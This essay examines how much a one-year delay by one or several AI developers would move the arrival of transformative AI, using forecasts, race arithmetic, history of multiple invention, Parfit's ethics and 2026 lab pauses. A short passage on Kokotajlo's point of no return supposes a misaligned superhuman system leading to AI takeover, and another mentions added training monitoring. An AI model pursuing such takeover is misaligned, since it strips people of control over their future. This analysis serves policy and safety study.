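# How much the exact arrival date of transformative AI matters when several developers are building it

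## What does it mean for transformative AI to arrive a year earlier or later?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to or larger than that of the industrial revolution. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, and people inside and outside those companies disagree about when it will arrive and whether later would be better. Each developer has its own arrival date, though people usually argue as if there were only one. A company that delays its own work by a year does not necessarily delay the technology by a year, and may only let another company build it first.

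Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was about to make AI risk a priority. He roughly defined it as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, then gave a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. First, AI systems could be able to do all the work of human scientists on some technology that goes on to drive such a transition. Second, they could be able to do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016. Third, AI itself could become the main driver of the transition, as surveillance or autonomous weaponry. A system that was excellent at designing experiments but poor at most other things could therefore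 count. This bar is mostly lower than the one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, or for superintelligence, which would greatly exceed humans in virtually every field.

Even with a lower bar, transformative AI would be a major event. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition pictured something much milder, like the "fourth industrial revolution" that businesspeople talk about. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did from the Black Death or the two world wars.

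### Why arrival takes a while

Nobody will be able to name the day transformative AI arrives. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers are climbing towards. The haze thickens gradually, and no single step takes them into the cloud, though later they are plainly inside it. The word "cloud" is still useful to them, especially when they are packing at the bottom of the mountain. Ord thinks it is "already getting a bit misty".

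No one knows how long AI's rise in capability will last, but Scott Alexander estimates part of it in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He looks at the gap between when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when, in 90% of fields, some AI clearly surpasses the greatest human minds. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under one year, 50% that it is under four, and 75% that it is under ten. A one-year shift is therefore a quarter of his median gap, and longer than the entire gap in his fastest cases. Lizka, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against imagining AGI arriving in today's world, since earlier, weaker systems may already have changed politics, research and public opinion.

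Anyone who gives a date for transformative AI has to choose which event counts as its arrival. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists half a dozen events that people use, often without saying which one they mean. Three of them matter most.

One marker is automated AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, uses the "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This marker matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that do the same, so later milestones could follow quickly. Some of this has begun. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic's progress was running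 at about twice its earlier rate (with a range from 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI (reported by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Broad economic effect is the marker closest to the word "transformative". Ord's examples are AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. This marker is also hard to define precisely. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that full automation of every occupation would be feasible by 2116. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and both concern what is technically possible, so the 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions and not from slow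 adoption.

Another marker is the point after which nobody can steer the outcome. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this is the date people should care about, and that it may come years before the usual milestones. In one of his examples, a developer has a superhuman system still locked away. Nobody knows how to align it (make its goals match what people want), others are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. Conquest might take years more, but the result is already settled. Kokotajlo allows that people might lose influence gradually, so this marker, like the others, could be spread over a period rather than fall on one day.

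A one-year shift in arrival is best measured by when a company or government project first has a system able to cause transformative change, whether or not that change has shown up yet. Karnofsky's detailed definition is based mostly on what systems could do, and Muehlhauser adds that the organisation's forecast did not require the full impact to have happened by the forecast date. Economic effect is a poor marker here because it depends on many other firms' decisions to adopt the technology, so it cannot be tied to one developer. Automated AI research can be, and it serves as a sign that transformative AI may be close. The point of no return is best treated as a deadline, because extra time after it does not help anyone who wants to change course.

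### Whose date moves?

Call the date at which one particular developer would reach transformative AI that developer's date. The field's date is the earliest of all the developers' dates, which is when the world first has the technology. With three developers:

field's date = min(A's date, B's date, C's date)

The lead is the time between the first developer's date and the second's. Suppose, for illustration, that A would build transformative AI in January 2030, B in July 2030 and C in April 2031. The field's date is then January 2030, and A has a six-month lead. A one-year change could affect these dates in three different ways.

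| What slips by a year | Field's date | Who is first | Extra time for safeguards before the field's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | January 2030 | A, by six months | None |
| A's work only | July 2030 | B, by six months | Six months |
| The work of every AI developer | January 2031 | A, by six months | One year |
| All of civilisation's progress, AI included | January 2031 | A, by six months | None |

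When only A slips, A loses twelve months and the world waits six. If B had been three weeks behind, the world would have waited three weeks. What changes for certain is who is first. When every developer slips, the order stays as it was and everything outside AI development gets an extra year: research on safety, laws, defences against engineered viruses. When all progress slips together, safety research and lawmaking slip too, so the technology meets the same world it would have met anyway, only with a later number on the calendar. (People still age during that year, and asteroids keep to their own schedule. Whether a shift of this sort leaves any lasting mark is a separate puzzle.)

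A year's delay can apply to one company, to the whole AI field, or to all progress, and people often confuse the three. Someone who says that humanity needs another year to prepare is talking about the whole field, so their claim isn't by itself a reason for one company to stop. Someone who says that a year is nothing in the history of civilisation is usually imagining all progress slowing together, which is not an argument against slowing AI alone.

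### What would have happened anyway

Moral philosophers developed the reasoning behind the row in which only A slips before the current AI race, when they were writing about career choice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagines Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired the next candidate, who would have saved nine. Sophie's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise, is one life a week. Replaceability is the degree to which others would do the same thing if one actor did not, and Sophie is about 90% replaceable.

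If a developer is in Sophie's position, the argument that its date matters little is simple. In the example above, A's year off delays the technology by only half a year, because B would have built it six months later anyway. A is therefore 50% replaceable for that year.

But an effect of half a year is still more than zero. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, made this point in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), where it apologised for overstating the idea. Replaceability makes a person's true impact smaller than it looks, but people kept taking this to mean that the impact was about zero. How much smaller it is depends on whether there is a replacement at all, how good the replacement is, and what the replacement would otherwise have been doing, all of which are hard to find out. 80,000 Hours also notes that on most moral views outside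 consequentialism, "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse for doing harm.

Suppose developers A and B would both build transformative AI in January 2030, and C would build it in April 2031. If only A or only B loses a year, transformative AI still first arrives in January 2030. If both lose a year, it arrives in January 2031. So A and B can each truthfully say that pausing alone would not change the arrival date, but it would be wrong to conclude that pausing together would not change it either.

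All of this arithmetic also assumes that a delay to A leaves the other projects' dates unchanged. That is an empirical claim, and it doesn't follow from defining the arrival date as the earliest of the projects' dates. B must be able to stay on schedule without A's methods, models or example, and B's investors must not be spending out of fear of A. B must also not slow down when the pressure eases or speed up when it sees a chance to win, and A's researchers must not move to B. Depending on which of these conditions fails, A's one-year delay could matter more or less than the table shows.

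### Not knowing the date and moving the date

Forecasts published in 2026 are decades apart. Lifland and colleagues wrote on 10 November that all of their forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, though as recently as December 2025 he said it was five to ten years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% confidence range is 3 to 100 years away. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of such forecasts, compares the short ones with that of an expert panel, LEAP, whose median for AGI is 2050. The panel sets a high bar for AGI, which must beat professionals in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs.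 The forecasts therefore differ partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they are forecasting different things. Lee also notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it.

The evidence does not settle who is right, and it would be rash either to rule out 2027 or to count on it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, responds to the 2027 forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in real work. The tasks AI can handle in that work are much shorter than the benchmark trends imply. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems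 managed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than those trends predicted. Both could be correct, since AI can improve faster than expected on benchmarks and still fall short of expectations in real work.

Expert forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, but that doesn't mean a one-year change in the actual date would matter little. When METR's report came out, Eli Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. This changed Lifland's estimate by three years without bringing the actual arrival three years closer.

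A traveller does not know whether her ferry leaves at nine or at noon, or exactly when she will reach the quay. If the captain holds the ferry for ten minutes, her chance of catching it rises by the probability that she arrives in those ten minutes. That increase could be large or very small, depending on the gap between her arrival and the ferry's scheduled departure, but uncertainty about the timetable does not make it zero.

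Uncertainty about how late safeguards will be partly supports the view that a year is unimportant. Suppose that what matters is whether safeguards are ready in time, and that they will be late by between zero and fifty years, with every value equally likely. Then delaying transformative AI by one year raises the chance that they are ready by two percentage points. That is a small change for most purposes, but it could be worth a great deal of effort for an event as large as the industrial revolution that might go very badly.

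Comparing early and late worlds also does not show how much a single year matters. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from the think tank Forethought, compares how well things would go given different arrival dates, leaving aside how likely each date is. Forethought estimates that, if AI does not take over, the future is worth 30 to 50% more if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55 to 90% more than if it comes in 2045. Dividing the first figure by eight does not give the value of a one-year delay. The 2035 world looks better partly because a late arrival suggests that AI progress is hard, and Forethought expects hard progress to make the final stretch slower and easier for institutions to handle. A deliberate pause does not make AI research any harder, so it would not bring that benefit, though it might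 help for other reasons.

### Two intuitions

Many people feel that a year's difference in when transformative AI arrives matters little if several developers are building it. If the leader stops, the others still have money, chips, similar methods and the same goal, so a developer less inclined to stop will build the technology slightly later. The leader will have given up its influence over how the technology turns out and delayed it very little.

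Others think a year could decide nearly everything. Mowshowitz writes that he has not seen any plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027, and concludes that "we need more time". If safety work is improving quickly but is not yet good enough, the last year before transformative AI arrives might matter more than the ten before it, and losing that year might be impossible to make up for.

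These views are less opposed than they look. Lifland and colleagues, who are about as alarmed as anyone, say the ideal would be an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would delay the whole field. Someone could agree and still think that a pause by one company would achieve almost nothing. The disagreement is over how much a year's delay by one developer would delay the others, and over what people would do with the extra time.

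## If one developer loses a year, how much later does the technology arrive?

Suppose the other developers keep to their schedules. Real rivals may not, but the assumption reduces the question to arithmetic. Even then, the answer depends on how well anyone can predict the order in which the developers will finish, a factor people rarely mention when they argue about pauses.

### When everyone's date is known

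If five developers are on track to reach transformative AI 24, 27, 30, 33 and 36 months from now, the technology first arrives in month 24. If the leader loses 12 months, it finishes in month 36, but the second developer finishes in month 27, so the technology arrives three months later. The delay would also be three months if the leader lost five years or shut down.

field's delay = the leader's slip or the leader's lead, whichever is shorter

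If any one of the other four developers slips by a year, the field's date does not move, because the leader still arrives in month 24. If all five slip by a year, the field's date moves by 12 months. The five separate effects add up to only three months, all from the leader, so three-quarters of the joint delay can't be attributed to any single developer.

The delay is longer when several developers stop for a year together. If the first two stop, the technology arrives six months later, and if the first three stop, nine months later. If the first four stop, the delay is 12 months, and the fifth developer stopping too would add nothing, since it was not going to arrive before month 36 anyway. The effect of any one developer's year therefore depends on who else stops. The second developer adds no delay if it stops alone, three months if the leader has also stopped, and nine months if the other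 four have all stopped. The leader adds between three and 12 months. A company's claim that its year makes no difference depends as much on the other companies' plans as on its own position.

### When nobody knows who will be first

Now suppose the developers have no fixed schedule. Each of the five has a 10% yearly rate of success, independent of the others and of how long it has been trying. (A 10% rate means a 9.5% chance of success within a given year.) The rates add up to 50% a year, and the expected wait is one divided by the total rate, so transformative AI is on average two years away.

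If one developer stops for the first year, the total rate is 0.4 during that year and 0.5 afterwards:

expected wait = (1 − e^(−0.4)) / 0.4 + e^(−0.4) × 2 ≈ 0.82 + 1.34 = 2.16 years

The 0.82 is the average time spent waiting during the first year. The 1.34 is the 67% chance that nobody has succeeded by the end of that year, multiplied by the expected wait of two more years from that point. The total of 2.16 years is 0.16 years, or about two months, longer than before.

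The two-month delay is an average. In about 92 cases out of 100, the developer would not have been the first to succeed during that year, so its pause changes nothing. In the other eight, it would have been first, and the technology arrives roughly 25 months later. Looking back, a developer would usually be right that its pause had no effect, but it couldn't have known that in advance.

If the developer leaves for good, the total rate drops permanently to 0.4, the expected wait rises to two and a half years, and the delay is six months. If all five stop for a year, the delay is exactly 12 months. A larger developer, with half the total rate because it has more computing power or better researchers, delays the field by about five months when it stops for a year.

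| Who loses a year | Delay if dates are fixed at 24, 27, 30, 33 and 36 months | Average delay if five equal developers succeed at random |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 3 months if it is the leader, otherwise none | 2 months |
| Two (the first two, if dates are fixed) | 6 months | 4 months |
| Three (the first three) | 9 months | 6.5 months |
| Four (the first four) | 12 months | 9 months |
| All five | 12 months | 12 months |
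| Sum of the five delays when each stops alone | 3 months | 10 months |

If arrival dates are fixed, the delays from each developer losing a year on its own add up to a quarter of the delay from all of them losing a year together. If arrival is random, they add up to more than four-fifths of it. So a developer that says "my year makes no difference" is nearly right if the race is predictable and it isn't the leader, and wrong otherwise.

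Someone might have no idea whether transformative AI is three years away or thirty, and still be confident that the second developer is three months behind the first. If the problem turns out to be harder than anyone thought and all five developers' dates move back by a decade, the gaps stay the same, and the leader's lost year still delays the technology by three months. Only uncertainty about the developers' relative positions makes one developer's lost year matter more. Forecasters disagree widely, but mostly about how far away the technology is for all developers, so their disagreement doesn't help a developer work out whether its own pause would matter.

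A rough upper limit on the average delay to the technology is the length of the developer's slip times the chance that the developer would otherwise have been first. One of five equal developers has a 20% chance, so losing a year delays the technology by at most 2.4 months on average. The actual average is a little lower because another developer may succeed in the meantime, and it is much lower if the race is predictable and another developer is close behind.

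The random-arrival model probably overstates how much one developer's delay matters. It treats building transformative AI like buying lottery tickets, where years of earlier purchases bring nobody any closer, but developers accumulate chips, data and experience. It also implies that the first developer to succeed leads the next by two and a half years on average, which few people who follow the industry would expect. In an intermediate case, each developer's date is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the same three-year window. A one-year slip by one developer then delays the field by about 1.1 months. The five separate effects add up to 5.5 months, a little under half of the year lost if all five slip together.

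### Has someone else usually been close behind?

People who think the date hardly depends on any one developer often appeal to history, which partly supports them. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) says they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found at least six men who claimed to have independently put electric power on the railways, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They concluded that an invention doesn't depend on a single inventor and is inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

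By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 examples of multiple discovery, in which several people independently discover the same thing. He noted that people had been independently noticing this pattern since at least the early 19th century. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators are concentrating on the problem. AI clearly has enough investigators to meet the second condition.

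The strongest statement of this view is *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011), in which a law professor argues that two or more teams independently developed almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. Robert Fulton was one of eight people who developed steamboats at about the same time, and the public remembers him mainly because he wrote a broad patent. James Watt contributed a particular version of the steam engine, not the original idea. Lemley's explanation is that many people try to meet a new demand at once, or a component suddenly becomes cheap and makes an old idea practical. Inventors also mostly take small steps from the same starting point, and physics limits the number of workable designs. When an invention did have only one inventor, Lemley thinks it often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

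In *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), on IPWatchdog, John Howells and Ron Katznelson accuse Lemley of getting the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complains of their insults and invites readers to look more closely at their claims. The dispute matters less than it might, because even an accurate list of coincidences can't show how common coincidences are.

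For that, somebody has to start from all the discoveries in a field and count how many had a second discoverer. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts:

- In 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians and scientists whether someone else had beaten them to a result. 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through, the chance per project was about 2.5%.
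- Hill and Stein studied structural biology from 1999 to 2017. Biologists deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database before they publish, and the deposits are usually confidential, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had been working on the same thing without knowing it. This was true of 2.9% of proteins.
- Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers took up. Of 3,488 such words, more than one paper introduced 197 (5.6%) in the same year. Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is nearer the rate of independent discovery, since sometimes the same author wrote both papers.
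- The US patent office made 1,329 rulings between 1998 and 2014 in disputes over who had invented something first. Set against some 6.3 million successful applications, that is a rate of 0.02%.

If someone drops an idea and the chance that another person publishes it is anywhere from 2 to 3% a year, it will probably still be unpublished after 20 years.

Transformative AI is hardly a random idea, though, and Clancy finds good evidence that important ideas attract more people. The most sought-after group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody has rediscovered it after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that there is plenty of redundancy in the search for central ideas but little in the search for minor ones.

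*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) supports this with a list of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and in 72, at least two people had succeeded or come close. Potter admits that it is hard to judge whether inventors worked independently. Thomas Hancock, for example, seems to have worked out how to vulcanise rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

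All this evidence is hard to apply to a one-year delay because people use the word "simultaneous" so loosely. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines within about a year of each other in the late 1930s. Potter also counts the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, long before Bell Labs went to patent its own in 1948, though Lilienfeld probably never built one. All three count as multiple inventions, but losing the first inventor might have delayed the telephone by a few hours, the jet engine by up to a year, and the transistor by two decades.

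Clancy's figure of 10% a year has the same implication. It works like the random-arrival model with everyone else's efforts combined into one rate, so the expected wait before someone else finds the idea is ten years. A discoverer can therefore bring an idea forward by a long time even if someone else would very likely have found it within a generation.

Some inventions arrived long after they were possible. Crawford (2022) asks why the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine took so long, and warns that a delay needs explaining only if the invention was both technically possible and had a market. Potter tried to measure such waits by asking Anthropic's AI model Claude when each of 166 inventions could first have appeared. In the results, excerpted on (Roughly) Daily, 30 inventions came on average more than a century after the earliest plausible date, and eight came more than a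 thousand years after it. It seems people could have used the safety pin much earlier but didn't think of it. The waits shrank over time, and 45 of the 60 inventions after 1900 appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward. Potter notes that these are an AI's guesses, and "ten years or less" is a coarse measure for studying a delay of one year.

Potter's list of inventions and Ogburn and Thomas's also leave out any idea that every inventor missed, so both make discovery look more reliable than it is. Comparing scientific communities that worked separately can reveal some of what one of them missed. Soviet and American mathematicians worked partly in isolation during the Cold War, and Clancy quotes the mathematician Persi Diaconis on a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Diaconis had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, and then learned that Soviet scientists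 had done a lot of work on such problems. The lists have an opposite bias too, because once someone publishes a discovery, everyone else stops looking for it, and there is no record of who would have found it a year later.

History makes it hard to believe that any single developer could prevent transformative AI by stopping, because too many people want it and know roughly what they are looking for. But history gives much weaker support to the claim that a replacement would be ready within months. A developer that wants to argue that losing a year would barely delay the technology needs evidence for that stronger claim, drawn from the actual gaps between today's developers.

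### "If we do not, someone else will"

Suppose the gaps do turn out to be small. Does a developer then have any reason to stop? The argument that it doesn't is much older than AI. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair defending British arms sales in 2002 on the ground that another supplier would step in. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

1. Building transformative AI before safeguards are ready would be very bad.
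2. If we stop, another developer will build it at almost the same time.
3. So our stopping would not prevent the bad outcome.
4. So the bad outcome gives us no reason to stop.

*Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr 2021) calls this the inefficacy argument and discusses it for cases such as driving a petrol car, where no single act makes a difference but enough acts together make things worse. With fixed dates, premise 2 is exactly true of four of the five developers and nearly true of the leader.

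Parfit (1984) gave the best-known reply in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. He begins by agreeing with much of the argument. In his example, four people standing on a platform can lift a hundred trapped miners to safety. Four people are already on their way, and you could save ten other people elsewhere. You should go elsewhere, even though your one-fifth share of the miners' rescue would seem to be twenty lives, because the miners will live whether or not you join. The same reasoning applies to a developer that could do something useful with its money and researchers instead of pausing.

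But Parfit denies that only the effects of a single act matter. X and Y shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If we look only at each act's own effect, neither has done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Two developers tied for first place are in the same position as X and Y, so step 4 doesn't follow from step 3.

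Parfit limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all choosing differently. Without that limit, we would have to include bystanders, because it is also true that the victim would have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. If the harm is the arrival of transformative AI before month 36, then with the fixed dates, the smallest group that could have prevented it by each pausing for a year is the first four developers. The fifth is a bystander, like Astaire. A developer that is far enough behind can correctly say that it is not responsible for this particular harm.

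In an unpredictable race there is less need for any of this, because each developer's act has an effect of its own. Another of the five mistakes is to ignore small chances of very large effects. Parfit's example is a voter with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the election affects two hundred million Americans, voting is worthwhile when the better candidate would benefit them, on average, by more than half as much as voting burdens the voter. A developer in the random-arrival model has about an 8% chance that its year off will delay the technology by two years. That is about eight million times the voter's chance, and the fact that such a delay is unlikely is a poor reason to ignore it.

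Parfit's reply is less clear about what a developer should do when the race is predictable and its rivals are certain to go on. He argues that people ought to join in a beneficial collective act when they believe enough others will join too, which gives no such instruction to a developer that believes nobody will. But he adds that someone who has done the best he could on his own may still have failed to do what he ought. He should also have asked whether he belonged to a group that could have done better together, and whether he could have persuaded the others. One way to do this is a conditional promise, in which each agrees to act only if all the rest agree. Parfit thought this impractical for large numbers of people, but it looks more feasible for four or five companies, provided they trust each other. So if a developer outside the lead pauses, nearly all the good it could do would come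 from getting others to pause too.

Some philosophers think appealing to the group isn't enough. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that any good account of these cases has to show that the individual's choice can influence the outcome, though it can then add other moral considerations. If Nefsky is right, telling a developer that it is one of the people holding a gun isn't enough. The developer also needs some reason to think its pause could help, either because it would make a joint pause more likely or because the order of finish is less certain than it seems. It seems fair to ask this of anyone urging a company to give up its lead.

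Parfit also describes a case that a developer could use in its own defence. X has tricked someone into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y knows this and does something that saves another person's life but also kills the poisoned man at once, without pain. Y has acted rightly and X is the real murderer. A company that builds transformative AI because a more reckless one is about to do so might see itself as Y. The comparison works only if the company would do some real good by getting there first, and only if the rival's course is already settled, just as the man had already drunk the poison. A company can't claim that its rivals' course is settled if its own progress is part of the reason they are hurrying.

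## How close together are the developers, and what did the pauses of 2026 show?

If its rivals keep to their schedules, a developer that loses a year delays transformative AI by no more than its lead over the closest rival. Nobody can measure that lead until the technology exists. For now, people can only measure how long one developer takes to match a model that another has released.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From February 2024 to June 2026, the developer with the top score changed 17 times. Epoch also estimates how many months Chinese models and open-weight models (ones anyone can download) take to match the best model's score. The UK government's AI Security Institute has made a similar estimate for cyber tasks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next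 AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes a 30 November essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave rougher figures.

| Leader | Follower | Gap | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top developer on Epoch's index | The developer that overtakes it | About 7 weeks (median) | Epoch AI |
| Best model | Best open-weight model | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best model | Best Chinese model | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
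| Best models on cyber tasks | Two leading Chinese open-weight models | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| One leading US company | Another | Rarely more than "a few months" | Amodei |
| Leading US companies | Major Chinese companies | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei |

Amodei had a reason to make the gaps sound small, since he was explaining why a six-week delay was a sacrifice. But Epoch's figures are about as small as his.

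If these gaps lasted until transformative AI, a one-year delay at one developer would matter very little. Suppose three US companies will each reach it within the same six-month window, with every date equally likely. If one of them loses a year, the technology arrives on average two weeks later. If all three lose a year and the first Chinese developer is seven months behind the American leader, the technology arrives seven months later.

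The 17 changes of lead also suggest that the order of finish is hard to predict, though they may exaggerate how much the developers' positions move. Two companies that are level but release models in alternate months would appear to swap the lead with every release.

### Why release dates can mislead

A company decides how long to keep a finished model private. If company A finishes a model in February and holds it for four months, while company B finishes an equally good one in April and holds it for one, the public sees B's model in May and A's in June. People then conclude that B is a month ahead, although A finished two months before B.

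Anthropic did hold a model for about that long. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and did not release them generally until June. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software vulnerabilities. The length of the lag depends on the starting date. It was about four months from the general release, six from April, when Anthropic announced the model and gave a few partners access, and eight from February. Nobody outside the Chinese company knows how long it had been holding GLM-5.3.

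The holding time between training and release also varies within one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that an Anthropic model codenamed Model 3 finished training in August or September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, identifies it as a variant of Model 3. That puts its holding time at six weeks to three months, compared with about four months for the first Mythos. A difference of several weeks is large when the median developer keeps the top score for only seven weeks.

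By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it already had Model 4. METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Rankings of public models therefore leave out some of the systems that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

An index like Epoch's estimates test difficulty and model ability from the same set of results, so adding more models can also change the scores of old ones. METR ran into a version of this problem when it studied Anthropic's rate of progress. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been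 too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either would make the index a poor guide to how far Anthropic was ahead or behind.

The measured gap can depend on the index. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra only two months earlier, so this gap is much shorter than Epoch's average of seven months. But one score on one index is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

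Even if the scores are right, a developer could be ahead on the well-specified tasks METR measured without being ahead on the messier work of running a research programme. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer who uses Anthropic's models every day complains that the newest one was usually the one to avoid, during the same period in which METR found progress doubling. One customer's experience doesn't refute METR, but companies may rank differently on tests than on whatever turns out to matter for transformative AI.

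Today's gaps may also not last. If AI doubled the speed of a leader two months ahead but did nothing for its rival, then after a year the leader would have made two years of progress at the old rate and the rival only one, leaving the rival 14 months behind. If AI doubled the speed of both, the lead would shrink to one month. METR's evidence covers one company and doesn't show which of these is happening. So the argument that a single developer's year hardly matters depends on followers speeding up about as much as the leader does, and the last few years of close competition are only moderate evidence that they will.

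### Four months without Mythos

The pauses of 2026 seem to offer a more direct test, because a developer held something back while its rivals carried on, and anyone could see what happened.

The longest pause was Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back from general release. From April, a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos Preview. An unauthorised group on Discord also got access on the first day, according to Freedom Bunker. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to everyone. Chinese developers were publishing new flagship models nearly every month that year. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

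Anthropic probably sacrificed less than four months, because companies always take some time to test a model and prepare it for release. If the wait of six weeks to three months for Mythos 5.2 is typical, caution added roughly one to two and a half months. Anthropic may also not have chosen the delay entirely freely. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the costly decisions Amodei listed, including this one, really were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced several of them. To the extent that this is true of Mythos, Anthropic would have released it late anyway.

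More importantly, releasing a model late is different from reaching transformative AI late. Anthropic had Mythos from February, and could keep using it and working on its successors while withholding it from the public. Withholding a model can still slow a company indirectly, through lost revenue or customers. But the Mythos episode mainly shows how delaying a product affects a company's public position, and provides little evidence of how delaying research affects transformative AI.

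### OpenAI stops three times

OpenAI's pauses did involve training. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI used the pause to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates that run's restart to 28 August, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

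Some of the slowdown outlasted the pause. Heath (2026) reports that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. That work was only part of OpenAI's internal use, but the added cost continues for as long as the monitoring does, whereas the pause lasted two weeks.

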